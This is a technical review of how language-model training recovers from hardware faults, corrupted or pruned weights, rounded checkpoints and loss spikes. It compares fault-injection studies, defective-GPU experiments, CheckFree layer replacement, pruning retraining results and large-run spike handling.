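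The two studies seem to disagree about faults that occur once in a hundred steps. A likely reason is that, for their long runs, Altenbernd and colleagues chose the most damaging faults they had found, let them last for several steps and injected them into the only processor. In their earlier trials, most kinds of fault had left the loss close to normal. The sensitivity of the measurements does not explain the disagreement. Tyagi and colleagues counted a model as changed if its perplexity differed by more than 1 percent, which corresponds to 0.01 in loss, so they would easily have seen gaps of about 0.1 like those in the other study.

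### How far to trust the step count

Altenbernd and colleagues divide the setback of 3,000 to 4,000 steps by the roughly 100 faults in each run, for an average setback of 30 to 40 steps per fault. This is one of the few such estimates published, but several features of the experiment limit its use.

The estimate is imprecise. The researchers measured the loss only every 1,000 steps, so they could not tell exactly when the healthy runs had reached the damaged runs' final loss. The damaged runs also varied a good deal. For the smallest model, the standard deviation of their loss was 0.037, which adds another 1,000 to 1,300 steps of uncertainty at the rate the healthy runs were improving.

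A larger problem is that the loss curve flattens. Towards the end of these runs, the healthy loss was falling by about 0.03 per thousand steps. If it later fell only a tenth as fast, the same gap of 0.11 would equal more than 35,000 steps of training, even though the model would be no worse. The runs stopped a tenth of the way through their learning-rate schedule, when the rate was still within about 2 percent of its peak. An operator therefore cannot use the estimate to predict how many steps of progress similar faults would undo near the end of a full run.

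Since the faults continued to the last step, the final gap combines permanent damage with the effects of recent faults that training had not yet repaired. If these runs had reached the error floor that optimization theory predicts for steady disturbances, doubling the number of steps would have doubled the number of faults without widening the gap, so the average gap per fault would have halved. If each fault instead leaves a permanent delay, the total delay would keep growing with more steps. The final losses fit both explanations, and only a period of clean training after the last fault could distinguish them.

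Altenbernd and colleagues tested only a single GPU, which could bias their result in either direction. Large runs average the gradients from many processors, which dilutes a moderate error from any one of them. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, averaging made one class of error nearly harmless but did not dilute others. Averaging also cannot dilute an infinite value, which would waste every processor's work on that step.

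The fault rates in these experiments were meant as stress tests and reportedly exceed the rates in real systems. If each of Meta's six incidents had set training back 40 steps, the total would have been 240 steps, very few for a run of that length. However, unlike a single injected fault, an incident can involve many errors, because a defective processor can produce them repeatedly before anyone finds it. The setback then depends on how long the processor stays in the cluster.

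### Conspicuous errors and lasting ones

Xia and colleagues tested whether the largest loss spikes do the most harm. For each damaged run, they measured the largest gap in loss from a healthy run at any step, and the gap at the final step. They divided each gap by the largest corresponding difference between repeated healthy runs, so a result above one meant that the gap was larger than any they had seen without faults.

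Researchers continued training two models of 124 million and 135 million weights from saved checkpoints for 800 to 950 steps. They corrupted the output of one part of the model in about one step in a hundred, using the same timing for each part they compared. Errors in several parts caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in certain other parts caused only modest jumps because later stages of the calculation damped them before they reached the output. These errors still distorted the weight updates, and they left the largest final gaps.

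The ranking held when the researchers changed the layer, the share of values they corrupted or the frequency of the faults. With one faulty step in a thousand, a run of about 800 steps contains roughly one fault, yet the inconspicuous kind still left a final gap larger than any difference between healthy runs. The effect of a single brief error can therefore outlast the visible disturbance, at least for several hundred steps.

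The lasting gaps may still be small in practical terms. The repeated healthy runs started from the same checkpoint and saw the same data, so their final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A gap several times that size counts as lasting damage here, but it would fall within the variation of 0.006 that Altenbernd and colleagues found between healthy runs with different starting weights. The runs were also too short to show whether the gaps are permanent.

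Xia and colleagues used more severe faults to evaluate protection methods on models of 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, with errors in nearly all 814 steps. When each error affected ten values, the loss in both models rose at most about 0.1 above normal and finished only about 0.02 above. When each error affected 100,000 values, both unprotected models broke down. A simple check for infinite or undefined values prevented the breakdown, but the models still finished with losses about 0.12 above normal. This damage is less obvious than a breakdown because the loss curve might look acceptable.

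Tyagi and colleagues observed a similar trade-off between number formats. Training software stores most numbers in 16 or 8 bits to save time and memory, and the formats differ in range and precision. The table shows how the smaller GPT-2 model's runs ended. "Near-normal" means a perplexity within 1 percent of the healthy value.

| Number format | Near-normal | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
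| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs almost always showed either no damage or obvious damage. FP16 runs crashed less often but were much more likely to end in a usable model of lower quality. With a fault at every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 for a healthy run, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or higher, a risk that an average over many runs would hide.

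Some damaged runs settled at a higher loss than the healthy run without ever producing an undefined value. Others matched the healthy run's loss while their weights moved steadily away from its weights. These results don't show compounding in the strict sense, because the simulated defect kept adding errors.

Tyagi and colleagues also tested some of the larger GPT-2 models on two language-understanding tests. Models whose loss had recovered after spikes, or had never visibly changed, still scored below healthy models. This result needs confirmation, because healthy runs can also differ by a point or more on a single test. If it holds, it would be an important exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability.

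They also report that faults which began earlier did more damage, which seems to contradict the prediction that late damage has less time to heal. They suggest that a model is more sensitive early in training. But their faults lasted until the end of the run, so one that began at step 2,571 had 5,142 more steps to do harm than one that began at step 7,713. The comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of longer exposure.

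Obvious damage does not always fade with further training. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, one run froze. An operator would soon have noticed the problem, but more training could not have repaired it.

### Machines with real defects

Ma and colleagues studied real faults rather than simulated ones, using 15 defective machines borrowed from a cloud provider. The machines had failed the provider's tests because they produced silent errors, and some had been healthy until customers used them for training. The researchers paired each defective machine with a healthy one. All the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

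On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the results in one type of calculation were wrong, while others made less than one error in a billion results, or none at all in that test. Errors came in clusters separated by long quiet periods. Some were huge, and at one point the wrong values on one machine were off by an average factor of trillions.

Even so, the errors had little effect on the gradient as a whole. To measure this, the researchers trained a model of about 8 billion weights and copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one after every step, so errors could not accumulate. The largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1 percent of the gradient's length, and on half of the machines it never exceeded 0.8 percent. In a large cluster, averaging with gradients from healthy machines would reduce such errors further.

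When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps, the weights drifted apart with almost no effect on the loss. On one machine, nothing differed for the first 450 steps, but then its weights quickly diverged. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors trigger the drift, but the shape of the loss surface determines its speed. Danovski and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their tiny networks.

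The favorable loss result applies only to early training. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 of the 2,500 steps, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs or larger models might reach regions where errors cause spikes.

They did see spikes in fine-tuning, where a finished model trains further on a narrower task. On each of the 15 machines, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, separately on six sets of questions. Of the 90 models, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy machine's model. Another 60 gave some different answers but had similar accuracy, and none fell short by 3 percentage points or more. On one set of science questions, six of the defective machines changed more answers than reshuffling the training data did, but all six models were more accurate than the healthy machine's.

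The other two models had an accuracy of zero. Both came from the machine whose loss spiked near the end of training. One was for a test of commonsense reading, where the late spike occurred, and the other was for English examination questions. Random guessing would have scored well above zero on multiple-choice questions, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. Too few steps probably remained for the model to recover from the late spike. A falling learning rate was not the cause, because the rate in these runs stayed constant after its initial rise. More training might have repaired the model, but the researchers did not report trying it.

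The machine that ruined both models had a worst gradient error of only 0.4 percent in the earlier experiment, while the machine with the 5.1 percent error produced sound models on all six tasks. Small errors in one training task therefore don't guarantee that a machine is safe to use for another. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real defective hardware, supports this. It finds that the impact of errors depends strongly on how stable the training is and on which region of the loss surface the model occupies.

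### Comparing injected and real faults

Injecting errors lets researchers control when a fault starts, how long it lasts and what it affects, so they can repeat an experiment and change one condition at a time. The studies by Altenbernd and Xia and their colleagues depend on this control to separate the effects of frequency, duration and location. But the results are only as realistic as the chosen errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that software injection has relied on hypothetical error patterns, and that researchers still know little about the patterns that occur in data-centre GPUs.

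Tyagi and colleagues tried to close this gap by simulating defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU. They recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns and replayed them during training. This makes the individual errors more realistic, but they still had to assume how often a defect becomes active and that only one processor is faulty at a time.

Faults can also arise in operations that an injection study leaves out. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted only one type of operation, which takes up much of the computing time in language models. When Ma and colleagues added an error check to that type of operation, it regularly raised alarms on only one of their defective machines. Most of the real errors may have occurred elsewhere. Alternatively, the errors may have been too small for the check to detect, or the extra work of checking may have reduced the load on the processor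 and so prevented some of them.

Errors on real hardware are genuine, but researchers cannot control them and may alter them by measuring. When Ma and colleagues checked one machine's results after each part of a calculation, it rarely made errors. When they checked only once per step, which kept the processor busier, it made errors in every step. Close monitoring can make a defective machine look safer than it is in normal use.

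All 15 machines had failed the provider's tests, so the sample contains only defects that those tests can catch. The ByteDance study suggests that many defective processors pass general tests and fail only in actual training. Its system finds them by replaying the exact work that preceded a failure, and it has resolved 40 incidents in production. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, draws on 35 million GPU-hours to develop a way of detecting errors during training. These studies cover far more hardware than any laboratory experiment, but their aim is to find faulty processors, which operators then remove, so they don't show what happens to a model when training continues on one.

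There is still little evidence from larger models. None of the injection studies used a model with more than 1.3 billion weights, and the 8-billion-weight model trained on defective machines ran for only a fortieth of its planned schedule. With FP16, Tyagi and colleagues found silent damage in 13.8 percent of runs with the larger of their two models and 11.0 percent with the smaller, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

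A more direct test of healing would continue training a checkpoint from a defective machine on healthy hardware to the end of the schedule, then compare the result with a run that never had errors. Ma and colleagues had the machines for such a test but did not report one. Altenbernd and colleagues came closest with their experiments on single bursts of errors, but they followed the recovery for only about 500 steps.

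## Experiments that damage the weights and then train on

Researchers have also damaged model weights directly and then continued training without further computation errors. This is closer to restarting from a corrupted checkpoint than most experiments with faulty processors, where errors continued until training ended. The damage is also often far larger, sometimes affecting half the model or more, yet training restores much of the lost performance. Some abilities return more slowly than others, and in some experiments the model hardly recovered its ability to do arithmetic.

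### Replacing lost layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a running signal, computes a correction and adds it to the signal. Large models often do not fit on one processor, so engineers split the stack into stages, each a block of consecutive layers on its own machines. If all the machines that hold a stage fail together, the training run loses those layers.

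The usual remedy is to roll the whole model back to a checkpoint. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, instead keep the surviving stages and fill the gap with an average of the two neighbouring ones. Their method, CheckFree, sets the weights $W_i$ of the lost stage to

$$W_i = \frac{\omega_{i-1}W_{i-1}+\omega_{i+1}W_{i+1}}{\omega_{i-1}+\omega_{i+1}}$$

where $\omega$ is the squared length of each neighbour's latest gradient. A neighbour with a large gradient probably still has more to learn, so it counts for more and the new stage can take over part of its work. Training continues from the current batch, with a learning rate 10 percent higher for the new stage so that it moves away from its neighbours faster.

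Blagoev and colleagues compared this rule with three simpler ones in a 500-million-parameter model whose stages had a 16 percent chance of failing. Replacing a failed stage with random weights slowed training the most. Copying the preceding stage worked much better, a plain average of the neighbours better still, and the gradient-weighted average best. Adjacent layers do partly similar work, so a neighbour's weights add roughly the right kind of correction, while random weights add noise to the signal that reaches every later layer.

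Corrupted values are more like random weights than like an average of the neighbouring layers. If an operator can trace the damage to one block of layers, it might therefore be better to replace that block with an average of its neighbours than to train on from the corrupted values.

The next table shows the number of steps, calculated from the reported training times, that the same model needed to reach a loss of 2.85 on text it had not trained on. Without failures, it needed 10,000 steps. CheckFree+ extends the method to also replace the first and last stages.

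| Chance of a stage failing per hour | Steps with CheckFree | Steps with CheckFree+ | Steps with rollback to a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,500 | 14,000 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 14,500 | 24,500 |
| 16% | 22,000 | 18,000 | 24,800 |

Each failure appears to set training back only slightly. The model has 24 layers in six stages, so each failure destroys about a sixth of the layers. If four to six stages could each fail at the 5 percent rate, the CheckFree run had some 70 to 110 failures, and each set training back by roughly 40 to 60 steps. At the 16 percent rate, the same calculation gives 20 to 35 steps per failure. These estimates are rough, but they show no sign that earlier failures made later ones more damaging.

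The rollback figures should be read with more caution. A run that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps should lose about 50 steps per failure, so tripling the failure rate should roughly triple the lost steps, but they rose only from 12,000 to 14,800. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training recovers from losing layers more strongly than the claim that CheckFree beats well-run checkpointing.

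Recovery was also incomplete when failures continued to the end. Blagoev and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 30,000 steps at the 16 percent failure rate and measured its perplexity on four collections of text. Converted to loss, the gap from a failure-free run was 0.07 to 0.09 with CheckFree and 0.01 to 0.06 with CheckFree+. Most of these gaps are several times larger than the usual variation between healthy runs, although Blagoev and colleagues call the performance similar. Some of the gap may come from recent damage that training had not yet repaired.

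The first and last stages are exceptions because each has only one neighbour and does specialized work. The first starts turning raw word codes into the signal the rest of the model uses, and the last prepares that signal for the final prediction. Replacing either stage with a copy of its neighbour therefore causes a large drop in performance.

CheckFree+ prepares for such failures by swapping the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the data in every step. The second stage therefore learns to do the first stage's work, and the two develop similar weights, so a copy of one can replace the other. The tables that convert words to numbers and back are small enough for neighbouring machines to keep exact copies. The swapping slows training somewhat even if nothing fails. Neither version can replace two adjacent stages that fail together, because the lost layers then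 have no intact neighbour on one side.

### Restarting from a rounded checkpoint

*Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) shows how small, separate instances of damage add up. It describes a checkpointing system at Facebook for recommendation models, which predict what users will want to see. These models can take up terabytes, nearly all of it in tables that hold a list of numbers for each item or category. To save space, the system rounds the numbers before storing them. In a 2-bit checkpoint, for example, each number is rounded to the nearest of four evenly spaced values.

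Training uses full precision, so the rounding does no harm unless the run fails and restarts from a rounded copy. Each such restart slightly changes almost every number in the tables. Eisenman and colleagues spread restarts evenly over a training job of 4 billion examples and counted how many were possible before the loss in accuracy exceeded 0.01 percent, the company's limit.

| Bits per number | Possible values | Restarts within the limit |
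|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 256 | More than 100 |

One restart from a 2-bit checkpoint stayed well below the limit, but two or more exceeded it. The harm accumulates rather than compounds, because each restart adds a new rounding error. It also depends strongly on the size of the error. The possible values are one-fifth as far apart at 4 bits as at 2 bits, and training could be restarted twenty times as often without exceeding the limit. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, harm grows with the square of the error, so an error one-fifth the size should do about one twenty-fifth of the harm.

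Further training cannot repair some of this damage because it never updates the affected weights. A recommendation model updates only the table entries that occur in the current batch. In one of Facebook's largest models, training on 11 billion examples changed only 52 percent of the model. If an item does not occur again after a restart, its entry keeps the rounding error. Most other networks update all their weights at every step, as Eisenman and colleagues point out, so rounding errors should fade more easily in a language model.

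The limit of 0.01 percent is also far below the normal variation in language models' test scores, so the same damage to a language model would probably go unnoticed. But the study shows why an operator should count past recoveries. Facebook's system chooses the precision based on the expected number of failures, and switches to 8 bits if a job fails more often than that.

### Retraining pruned models

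Pruning removes part of a trained model so that it is smaller and needs less compute to run. Developers usually retrain the model afterwards, so pruning provides a lot of evidence about recovery. Pruning does less initial harm than random damage of the same size, because developers try to remove the parts that matter least. But the removed parts stay removed, so a pruned model may lack the capacity to recover fully, whereas a model with accidentally corrupted weights keeps its full size and training can make every weight useful again.

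In early experiments, several groups, including Gromov and colleagues (2024), found that models could lose 20 to 25 percent of their layers and keep more than 80 percent of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In its Minitron project, Nvidia pruned models more heavily and then retrained them on large amounts of text, with the original model as a teacher. These studies did not determine how much the surviving weights contributed and how much the retraining would have achieved from any starting point.

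In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), removed half of its weights in various ways, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same reduced size from random weights, some on the 50 billion retraining tokens and some on all 250 billion. The table gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

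| What the researchers removed | Pruned, then retrained on 50 billion tokens | From random weights, 50 billion tokens | From random weights, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the layers (Minitron-depth) | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Part of every layer (Minitron-width) | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Part of every layer (FLAP) | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Half of the individual weights (Wanda) | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

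After training on the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned model beat the model that started from random weights. If we assume that the loss falls by the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles, the model that lost half its layers was as good as one trained from random weights on about 170 billion tokens. Subtracting the 50 billion tokens of retraining, the surviving layers kept the benefit of about 120 billion of the original 200 billion tokens. Minitron-width's surviving weights kept the benefit of about 150 billion. The last two models did better than even keeping the benefit of all 200 billion would explain, probably because the larger original model had learned more from the same text than a small one could.

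Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning individual weights preserves knowledge that extra training from scratch cannot replace, but that training from scratch can catch up when pruning removes whole components. However, FLAP removes whole components, and it still had the largest lead in perplexity over training from scratch on 250 billion tokens. It also scored higher on their eight-test average (66.5 against 65.1 percent). Which parts are removed may matter as much as how large they are.

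The researchers also varied the amount of retraining from 10 to 500 billion tokens. The pruned models kept a lower loss than models that started from random weights, but the gap narrowed as training went on. This suggests that the starting weights matter less after long training, so damage to them may matter less too. But the gap in loss would also narrow if the pruned models stayed a fixed number of tokens ahead. A damaged run could likewise stay a fixed number of tokens behind even as its gap in loss narrowed.

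Damage can be so severe that the surviving weights are almost useless. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of a model's 32 layers, the pruned model did no better after 50 billion tokens of training than one trained from random weights, and it did slightly worse on some tests. An operator with a checkpoint this damaged would lose little by starting again.

### Which abilities return last

*PASER* (2025) measured language modelling, common sense, mathematics and programming after four kinds of pruning, and found that each kind damaged the four abilities to very different degrees. Retraining that restores general fluency may therefore leave a specialized ability far less recovered.

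Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, studied which abilities are slowest to return. They removed a quarter of the layers from several open models and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model. After fine-tuning, a Llama model had about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests, where it only has to rank given answers, but 63 percent on tasks that required it to write out an answer, such as solving mathematical problems or writing code.

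To give the pruned models a better chance to recover, they then trained all the remaining weights on the type of school mathematics problem in the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, but the original model had scored 79.3. Qwen recovered from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 originally. Mistral reached only 11.3 percent, about a quarter of its original 46.1. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at problems, also brought only limited gains when applied after the general fine-tuning.

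Part of the difficulty was basic arithmetic. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but calculated that 32 times 6 is 364. To rule out trouble with long answers, the researchers asked for sums with a single-digit answer and checked only the first digit. Pruning cut the average accuracy of three models to 29 percent, and fine-tuning restored only part of the loss. Pruned models also made more syntax errors in code, such as closing a bracket with one of a different kind.

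The effect of the damage depended heavily on its location. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, removing some layers had almost no effect, while removing others made performance in mathematics or programming collapse. The ability to summarize news articles usually survived in both cases. The position of the critical layers varied between models. An operator therefore cannot tell from the size of the damage alone which abilities are at risk.

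More retraining does not necessarily close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public Minitron model after half its layers were removed and it was retrained on about 94 billion tokens. Pruning had reduced accuracy on the arithmetic test from 58 to 13 percent, little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing a digit. The retraining and a further round of fine-tuning did not restore it. The model kept about half of the original score in school mathematics and a third in programming.

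This result suggests, but does not prove, that the damage was permanent. Minitron's developers reported much better performance after further stages of training that included mathematics and code. The model also has only half as many layers, so it may lack the depth for some calculations, however long it trains. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. A fairer test for a damaged checkpoint would keep all the layers, scramble some of them and measure arithmetic during later training. The CheckFree study did something similar, but it judged recovery by loss and perplexity, which would not reveal a lasting weakness in arithmetic.

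*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports that instruction following is the first ability to decline when a model is pruned, but also accounts for most of what retraining recovers. Retraining on general instructions raised the average score by 0.010, and a mixture of general and specialized data raised it by 0.009. Specialized data alone raised it by 0.005, which may be due to chance, and general or mixed data seemed to help more even on the specialized tests. These gains are small, but they favour broad data for repairing a damaged model.

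### Different models of equal quality

Damage can also lead a run to a different solution that is no worse. The iteration-cost theorem does not cover this case, but Kwok and colleagues tested it with a design they call spawn-and-perturb. They made two identical copies of a partly trained network, disturbed one, and trained both under exactly repeatable conditions, so any difference between the finished networks comes from the disturbance.

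To decide whether the finished networks share a basin, they calculate the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The barrier is the largest rise above what simple interpolation between the two end losses would give:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\,\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.53, the barrier is at least 1.4. A barrier near zero means the networks are in the same basin.

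Most of these experiments used small networks that classify images into ten categories. The extreme sensitivity to a single changed weight had faded considerably by 0.5 percent of the way through training, although the learning rate was still rising to its peak. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, led to a different basin.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in two image classifiers with an even smaller disturbance. In one network, significant barriers appeared only if the disturbance came in about the first 2,500 steps. In the other, training changed from sensitive to stable after roughly 100 to 500 steps. They also tracked how strongly a training update on one image would affect the network's output on others. These effects changed rapidly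 at first and then stayed within a narrow range, which suggests that the network had settled on a general way of solving the task.

Training choices affect how long the sensitive period lasts. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate and a wider network with fewer layers all made training more stable. The Adam optimizer and weight decay, both used to train most language models, made it less stable. After the earliest phase, networks withstood disturbances in random directions better than disturbances along the gradient of a training batch.

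Despite this instability, the disturbed networks all reached an accuracy of 88 to 90 percent, and higher barriers were not associated with lower accuracy. The networks did differ in what they had learned. Reordering their neurons to match did not remove the barriers, and averaging the outputs of an original and its disturbed copy gave better results when the two differed more. The disturbance had an effect similar to starting the run with another random seed.

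A small, brief corruption in the first steps of a run is therefore likely to change the finished model a great deal without much effect on its quality. This could still cause practical problems, because an engineer who repeats the run to check for faults will get different weights, and averaging the two models' weights will not work if there is a high barrier between them. However, the evidence for training from scratch comes from small image networks, and nobody has shown how long the sensitive period lasts in a large language model.

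### When timing makes damage last

The experiments above disturb the weights once, but longer disturbances early in training can do permanent harm. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Achille and colleagues, who temporarily corrupted the training data of neural networks. The networks never fully recovered if the corruption happened during an early critical learning period, though training on good data could reverse the damage if it happened later.

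This kind of damage differs from the early disturbances found to be harmless, so the two findings need not conflict. A single change to the weights is as likely to lead to one good solution as to another. Many steps of training on poor data repeatedly push the network towards features that suit that data, while it is still settling on a general way of solving the task. A defective processor that makes the same kind of error for thousands of steps may be closer to training on poor data than to a single change. Early damage is therefore not safe to ignore merely because plenty of training remains.

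Some evidence also suggests that models become more fragile after very long training. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT, an early language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining (the long first phase on general text). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on several language tasks and disturbed it along the way. The final checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the tasks, whereas longer pretraining had made fine-tuning more stable in image networks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when OLMo, a more recent model with about a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on mathematical problems. The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 4 billion to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

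The final checkpoint was the most likely to end in a different basin, but it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning on both BERT tasks. On the task of matching questions with sentences that answer them, it reached 91 percent accuracy, compared with 89 and 84 percent for the earlier checkpoints. On the other task, it reached 66 percent and the earlier ones reached 64.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the longest-trained model had fitted its pretraining data too closely, noting that before fine-tuning it was less accurate on these two tasks than the earlier checkpoints. This is weak support, because all the scores were between 44 and 54 percent on two-choice questions, where guessing gives about 50. They connect their result to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025), which links very long pretraining to this kind of brittleness.

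If that link holds for large models, a change of a given size would harm a checkpoint more near the end of a long run than earlier. The falling learning rate already leaves less opportunity to repair late damage, so the two effects would reinforce each other. The harm might also not appear until fine-tuning.

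## Loss spikes in large training runs

Training runs can also be damaged without faulty hardware or altered weights. The loss suddenly jumps, and engineers have to decide whether to wait for it to fall or roll back to an earlier checkpoint. These loss spikes are the best evidence on recovery in very large models, because researchers' deliberate experiments have used much smaller ones. Short spikes usually pass without intervention, but long ones can ruin a model. Rolling back doesn't always help, because the earlier checkpoint may already contain the cause.

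### Narrow and wide spikes

*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Ant Group's Ling models, distinguishes narrow loss spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last only a few steps and have little effect on the model, while wide spikes last longer and can push test scores down to about the level of random guessing. The larger Ling model has 290 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, so these observations come from a far larger run than any of the experiments with injected faults.

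Wide spikes are especially dangerous in mixture-of-experts models like Ling. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeng and colleagues report that a wide spike can upset the router, so that some experts receive too many tokens and others too few. The imbalance then tends to grow and can destabilize the whole model. It probably grows because an expert that receives few tokens learns little, which makes the router even less likely to choose it. This is one of the few reports of damage compounding in a large production run, but it is based on the engineers' observations, not a controlled comparison.

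*K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, counts a loss spike when the loss at a step exceeds the median by more than five times the typical deviation from that median. This rule measures a spike's height but not its width, which the developers used to decide whether to roll back. They let training continue through narrow spikes and rolled back only after wide ones. Loss spikes and jumps in the size of the gradient were both more frequent in the first half of pretraining.

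Sudden changes in the loss can come from the data or from how the loss is calculated, so an engineer should rule out both before deciding that a checkpoint is damaged. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a run to unusual training text, such as a passage made up of one repeated token. Later in the run, the loss dipped briefly 16 times in each phase of training because duplicate texts had ended up at the same position in each of 16 blocks of data. The loss also shifted when the developers moved to a different cluster, where the software calculated one part of it differently, although the model itself had not changed.

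### What operators have tried

The engineers who trained Google's PaLM rolled the model back about 20 times, each time to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before the spike began. They therefore repeated about 2,000 steps, plus any they had trained between the start of each spike and the decision to roll back.

The PaLM engineers also tested whether the data they skipped after each rollback had caused the spikes. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), they trained on the same batches again from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not return. The data therefore caused spikes only when the model and optimizer were in a vulnerable state. When the loss diverged while training OPT-175B, another early large model, Meta's engineers also went back to earlier checkpoints, but they lowered the learning rate before resuming.

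Skipping data does not remove a run's vulnerability to loss spikes. Chen and colleagues produced fast spikes in small models, then tried skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring an earlier optimizer state. The next spike came only a few steps later. PaLM's long series of spikes is consistent with this result, since each rollback may have removed one trigger but left the run vulnerable to the next.

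LLM360 had a similar experience with K2, an earlier model in the same family as K2-V2. According to *K2 Spike 2*, a note published with the model's checkpoints, the first major spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The developers discarded that stretch of training and restarted from checkpoint 160. Training returned to normal, but a second spike began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints.

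Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, saw repeated loss spikes when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The loss recovered quickly each time, so the team kept training. The spikes became a serious problem between steps 70,000 and 80,000, when the run had used about 2.7 trillion tokens. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also dates the persistent spikes to about step 70,000.

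The team tried many remedies, but none worked. In *qk norm*, Mukherjee lists limiting the size of updates, skipping steps with unusual losses or gradients, skipping the steps where spikes had occurred, and replacing the optimizer with Muon, a newer one. According to Marin's table of the run's phases, these attempts took about 2,000 steps and 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the training completed by then.

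The spikes ended when the team switched to the architecture of another model, Qwen3 32B, which includes a component called QK-Norm. A language model compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier words matter for the next one. If these vectors grow too large, the results become extreme. Raschka explains in *qk norm* that QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them. He also warns that its effect is hard to isolate in another model, OLMo 2, because the developers moved other rescaling steps at the same time.

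In Marin's run, the loss recovered after each early spike, but the weakness that caused the spikes remained in the architecture and the weights. A rollback within the first 80,000 steps would not have changed the architecture.

Zeng and colleagues avoid most rollbacks by handling spikes automatically. When the software detects a spike, it discards that update and mixes the batch back into later training data. If the spike persists when the software repeats the step, it lowers the learning rate for that step. They report that the larger Ling model had no wide spikes after they combined this method with measures to keep the experts balanced and limit extreme values. Discarding an update loses one step of work, while PaLM's engineers repeated about a hundred steps for each spike. But the method works only if the software detects the spike before the bad update reaches the weights.

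### How Adam can cause its own spikes

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can become vulnerable to loss spikes even with sound data and hardware. Adam divides each update by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. When this average lags behind the current squared gradients, the updates can become too large for the curvature of the loss.

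Plain gradient descent diverges when the learning rate is too large for the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, and a weight is at distance $\theta$ from the minimum. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, the distance shrinks. If it is above 2, the step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther away on the other side. At 2.5, the distance grows by half at every step and is about 58 times its original size after ten steps.

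Adam replaces $\eta$ with $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the average of squared gradients. It also averages the gradients themselves with a decay rate $\beta_1$, which lets it tolerate larger steps. Bai and colleagues show that training is stable as long as

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v}} < 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the limit is 38. In tests on a quadratic loss with a curvature of 1, using several learning rates, the loss always fell steadily at first and then jumped when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reached about 38. The curvature is the same everywhere, so the spikes cannot have come from the run entering a more sharply curved region, which is a common alternative explanation.

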